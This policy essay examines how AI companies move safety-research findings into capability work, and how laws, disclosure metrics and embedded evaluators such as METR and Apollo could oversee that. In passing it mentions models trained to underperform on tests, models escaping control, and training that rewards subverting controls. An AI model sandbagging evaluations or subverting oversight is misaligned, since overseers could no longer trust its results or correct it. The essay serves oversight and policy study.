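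### Separate the uses, accept the mixing, or slow down

One argument for separating safety uses from capability uses is that a barrier could prevent some capability gains with little loss of safety. For example, retuning a safety dataset purely to raise coding scores does not improve the original safety fix, so a developer could prohibit it without weakening the fix. Stix and colleagues found limits on internal access and use in other safety-critical industries, and they recommend tiered access to the most advanced internal models, based on necessity. A developer could apply the same idea to findings, although they do not propose this. The case for separation is strongest during a slowdown, when safety findings could supply much of the remaining capability progress.

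At today's shares of research effort, doing more safety research and letting its findings reach capability work looks better than separating the two. In the simple spillover model, with a spillover fraction of 0.3 and a 6% safety share, perfect separation lowers capability input by only about 2%. Raising the safety share to 12% without any separation would lower it by about 4% and double the safety research. However, companies can promise a higher share and not deliver it, as OpenAI's disbanded superalignment team suggests. They can also relabel capability work as safety. A higher share also doesn't address the rare safety finding that turns out to be a major capability advance.

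A limit on the pace of capability training would make the source of a finding matter less. If a company may only improve its models so fast, it gains little by using safety research to make them more capable, and nobody has to guess anyone's purpose. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic supported decisions not to scale as fast as possible, whether companies made them alone, agreed on them together or had them imposed by governments. He has since called for a slower pace in more detail. But efficiency findings can cancel out a cap on compute, so the limit would have to cover how capable the resulting models are. Developers might then hide their models' abilities or train them to do badly on the tests. A company that held back alone would also risk falling behind its competitors, and if Amodei is right that safety needs capable models, its safety research would suffer too.

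A pace limit deals with the problem most directly but depends on cooperation that doesn't yet exist. Without waiting for that cooperation, a developer can protect its tests and require approval for retuned safety data. A general barrier between safety and capability staff would be much harder to justify, since it would slow the safety work and probably wouldn't stop findings from getting through.

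### Knowledge in few hands

Restricting access to findings still leaves some people who can see all of them. Under the arrangement Amodei described, a very small group knew all of Anthropic's compute multipliers. That group would know better than anyone else how capable the company's next models could become, and how soon. Because most employees would know only their own part, fewer people could notice a dangerous combination of findings and object to it.

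Stix and colleagues worry that a company whose AI systems rapidly improve one another could, undetected, accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. Charnock and colleagues warn that insiders could misuse very capable internal systems with no outside oversight. Secrecy about training insights would be only one contributing cause of either outcome. A leak would also be dangerous, because a careless developer or a hostile government could then use the finding.

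Banks had the same trouble with executives above the wall, and they addressed it by documenting what those executives received and monitoring what they did with it. An AI company could log every restricted finding its leaders open. It could also include someone from outside their chain of command in each restricted group. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use their internal models, how senior those employees are, and whether access comes in tiers. A developer could publish the same information for restricted findings, along with the number of people who can see all of them.

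## What regulators and outside evaluators can see

Suppose a product team retunes the safety team's self-checking examples to raise the next model's coding score. Anyone inside the company who can read the training code could find out. Outsiders depend on what the company reports to regulators, publishes or shows to visiting evaluators. None of the main laws and codes on internal use of AI clearly requires the company to disclose this change. An evaluator with enough access could discover it, but the evaluations whose scope is public were designed for other purposes.

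### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers internal use. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

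The definition of catastrophic risk greatly limits what those summaries have to cover. It includes only the risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Better coding scores don't meet this definition. A finding that made models much better at hacking might contribute to such a risk, but the company could assess the resulting model without mentioning the finding.

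Even if a summary did mention the self-checking examples, few people would read it. The Office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office must produce an annual anonymised report, but only on critical safety incidents. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention these summaries.

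An earlier version of the bill would have made developers disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. Lawmakers removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to describe the training recipe. The developer can redact trade secrets, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

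An employee could report what the product team did, but the act's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most engineers who work on training recipes are presumably not in that group. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation, but retuning a dataset for coding doesn't violate anything.

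The act could become more useful if developers committed to more in their frameworks. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so if the framework required a use review, skipping the review would break state law. But the act doesn't make developers include that requirement, and a developer that did could later remove it, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

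### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering how developers use findings. Developers that sign this voluntary code report to the European Commission's AI Office on their most capable models. Under Measure 7.1, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, they report how they have used each model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

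A developer could truthfully answer that it used the model to write training code and generate data for its successor. The AI Office would then know that AI-generated findings had probably entered a commercial model, but not which ones, or whether any had started as safety research. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor California's act specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

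Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company never releases. The Act applies mainly to models and systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

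People who want the Act to cover internal research can argue that a model that writes the next commercial model's training code is essential to that product. Their opponents can reply that this is development work that Article 2(8) exempts. The recital gives the broader reading some support, but recitals only guide interpretation, and the exemption is in the Act itself. The dispute matters less when a developer does its research with a model that it also sells in Europe, because the Act already covers that model.

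New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has yet had to report under it. Charnock and colleagues say that the act, California's act and the EU Code all require private periodic reports. Those reports would help regulators learn about the internal use of training insights only if regulators asked about findings as well as dangerous models.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. Auditors can ask for records that a company would leave out of its own summary. But if they check only whether a developer follows its published framework, they will have little to examine, because none of the three best-known developers' frameworks requires a decision about how to use a finding.

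### Two proposals for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of the changes to their frontier training pipelines human experts review, and how they review them. That share is the most relevant number in either proposal because it concerns the point at which a finding is incorporated into training.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 pipeline changes in a month, experts review 900 of them, and the developer reports a 90% review rate. If only 20 of the changes have much effect on the model's abilities, all 20 could be among the 100 that no expert reviewed. The reviewers may also have checked only for bugs. A reviewer could read the product team's modified dataset, confirm that the code works and approve the change without knowing that the examples came from a safety project.

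The share of changes reviewed by people would still show whether people were becoming less involved. If it fell from 90% to 40% in six months, a regulator would have good reason to ask what had replaced the missing reviews. The developer could make the share more informative by reporting it separately for changes that alter what a model learns and for code that only makes training faster.

Charnock and colleagues also define internal deployment more usefully than most earlier work. Their definition includes any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Many other definitions include only models that nobody outside the company can use, so under them a developer wouldn't have to mention findings it generated with a model it also sells to the public.

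Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking how automation affects AI progress and oversight. They recommend that companies measure whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Companies could do this most easily by testing AI systems on both kinds of research task and surveying staff. Controlled trials that compare people with AI systems could also help, but would take much more effort.

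These comparisons could show whether safety research is falling behind, but not whether its results are used in capability work. Suppose agents complete 60% of both the safety tasks and the capability tasks, so automation looks balanced. If a third of the safety results also raise capability and no capability results improve safety, the developer's overall progress is much less balanced than the scores.

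| Proposed measure | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task that internal models do (Charnock and colleagues) | Whether models generate training data or carry out AI research | Whether safety findings feed into that work |
| Time that models work without human steering (Charnock and colleagues) | Whether people are likely to notice side results | What the models found |
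| Scores on safety and capability research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | Which kind of research the models do better | Who uses the results |
| Staff surveys (Chan and colleagues) | Whether safety teams report smaller speed-ups | Findings that pass between teams without the staff knowing |
| Distribution of computing (Chan and colleagues) | How much the developer spends on each kind of work | Cheap findings with large effects |

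Anthropic's figures on its safety share of computing are an early example of the last measure, and they have this weakness.

Neither proposal includes a count of the changes in a released model that came from safety research, though that count would answer the question most directly. A developer with a register of findings could produce it, and could also report how many of those changes it had retuned for another purpose since the safety team tested them. Without a register, the developer would have to reconstruct the origin of each change from code, transcripts and people's memories.

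### What METR could check in Anthropic's risk report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how weak the evidence for such a claim can be, even when a company invites outside review.

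Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. METR also thought the follow-up messages might have encouraged people to give answers that implied less risk, although the summaries it received showed no sign of strong pressure. The survey's wording might have had a similar effect, since it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the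 next three months.

METR (2026) originally objected to how Anthropic had counted the missing answer. Anthropic was expected to correct this and to make clear that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements. METR's updated review anticipated those changes and no longer criticised how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still objected to the reasoning. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

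METR's objection most relevant to the use of findings was that Anthropic had focused on full automation. Progress could speed up enormously if AI systems ran every experiment and analysed every result, even if people still chose the overall direction. A company could therefore correctly report that no model could replace a researcher while its models supplied much of the next training recipe.

METR recommended that Anthropic also track the efficiency of its training algorithms over time. Unlike a survey, this would measure the combined effect of the findings Anthropic adopted. It would not show where those findings came from or how many began as safety research.

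The terms of the review also let Anthropic limit what the public could learn, by redacting sensitive information or vetoing publication altogether. Anthropic did neither, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

Outside review of the next Risk Report, from August, also came after publication. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review but had not used it. METR nevertheless published reviews of two sections, on 20 October and 5 November. If a developer can finish a training run every month or two, a review that takes two or three months may describe a training recipe the developer has already replaced.

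### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company could in principle follow a finding from one team to another. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

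Later that month, six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the steps are voluntary, and that evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and companies that hold most of the power.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. A firm in Accenture's position might still do careful work, but it would have more to lose from an unwelcome report than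 a nonprofit with its own funding.

By mid-October Anthropic had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. His objection is fair for a general audit, but a team that small could still investigate a narrow question well, such as where the changes in one training recipe came from.

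OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms in detail.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly act against their developers' intentions, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Among other things, the team will use selected training data and records of interventions in training to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting controls. These records might show how a safety finding was added to a training recipe, but Apollo will be looking for training that encourages subversion, not for safety data that a product team reused to improve coding.

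METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Either team might come across a reused safety finding, but neither is assigned to trace one.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who plan to use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. An explanation of why a run is going wrong is a training insight that could help OpenAI make a model safer, more capable or both, so a use review would need to cover findings from evaluators as well as from employees and agents.

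Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, can talk only to certain people, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, by Zvi's account, also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says colleagues had no good answer when he asked why evaluators still had to negotiate for small improvements in access.

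Those limits matter for tracing a finding because a product team may discuss the source of an idea only on Slack or in a meeting. Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction is a reasonable safeguard against publishing rumours, but readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

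### Trade secrets and the proposed answers

A public list of the changes that improved a model would let a rival copy months of work. Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions in METR's November study partly for this reason, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat.

Companies also worry about evaluators who later work for a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion: having company employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. The bar on working at two developers seems sensible, but having employees watch the teams could stop other employees from speaking openly, especially about a decision by their own managers.

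The harder disagreement is over who decides what evaluators may publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

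Redaction works poorly when the confidential details are themselves the evidence. According to Infobae, METR conceded that its November report was not transparent about the evidence behind it, and that the public had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Readers could still learn METR's overall estimate, but they would learn much less from a report on how a company used a particular safety finding if the company removed the description of the finding and the name of the team that used it.

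Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements. Some information could become public after a short delay. They concede that developers would still face some risk, since a regulator may dislike what it learns. That possibility is a benefit of confidential reporting for public accountability.

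Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially, potentially as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregation would work best for simple numbers, but there are so few frontier developers that an aggregate could reveal information about individual companies. Suppose three companies report that 2%, 5% and 11% of their recipe changes came from safety research, and a regulator publishes the average, 6%. The company that reported 2% can work out that the other two averaged 8%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. This loss of secrecy may be acceptable, because a rival can't learn how to make any of the changes from the percentage.

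An average across companies hides which one most needs attention, so the regulator should see each company's figure even if the public sees only the average. An independent party would have to check the figures, because otherwise each company would decide for itself what counted as safety research.

An embedded evaluator could do that without publishing any secrets by starting from the finished recipe. The evaluator would pick changes at random and trace each one back through the code and transcripts to the experiment that first suggested it. If 5% of the changes were safety findings that a team had reused for capability without approval, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ would be

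$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If 5% of the changes were of this kind, a random sample of 59 would have just over a 95% chance of including at least one. At two hours per change, a team of six could trace the sample in about half a week. If only 1% were of this kind, the team would need a sample of 299 for the same chance, which would take about two and a half weeks.

Starting from the recipe can reveal findings that sampling the register would miss because nobody entered them. This method would still fail if the company had deleted the transcripts or an engineer had reproduced a finding from memory. The evaluator should report how many changes had no traceable origin, since a large number would itself be a warning. A statement that "four of 59 changes began as safety findings, two had no approval for capability use, and nine could not be traced" would give a competitor almost nothing to copy.
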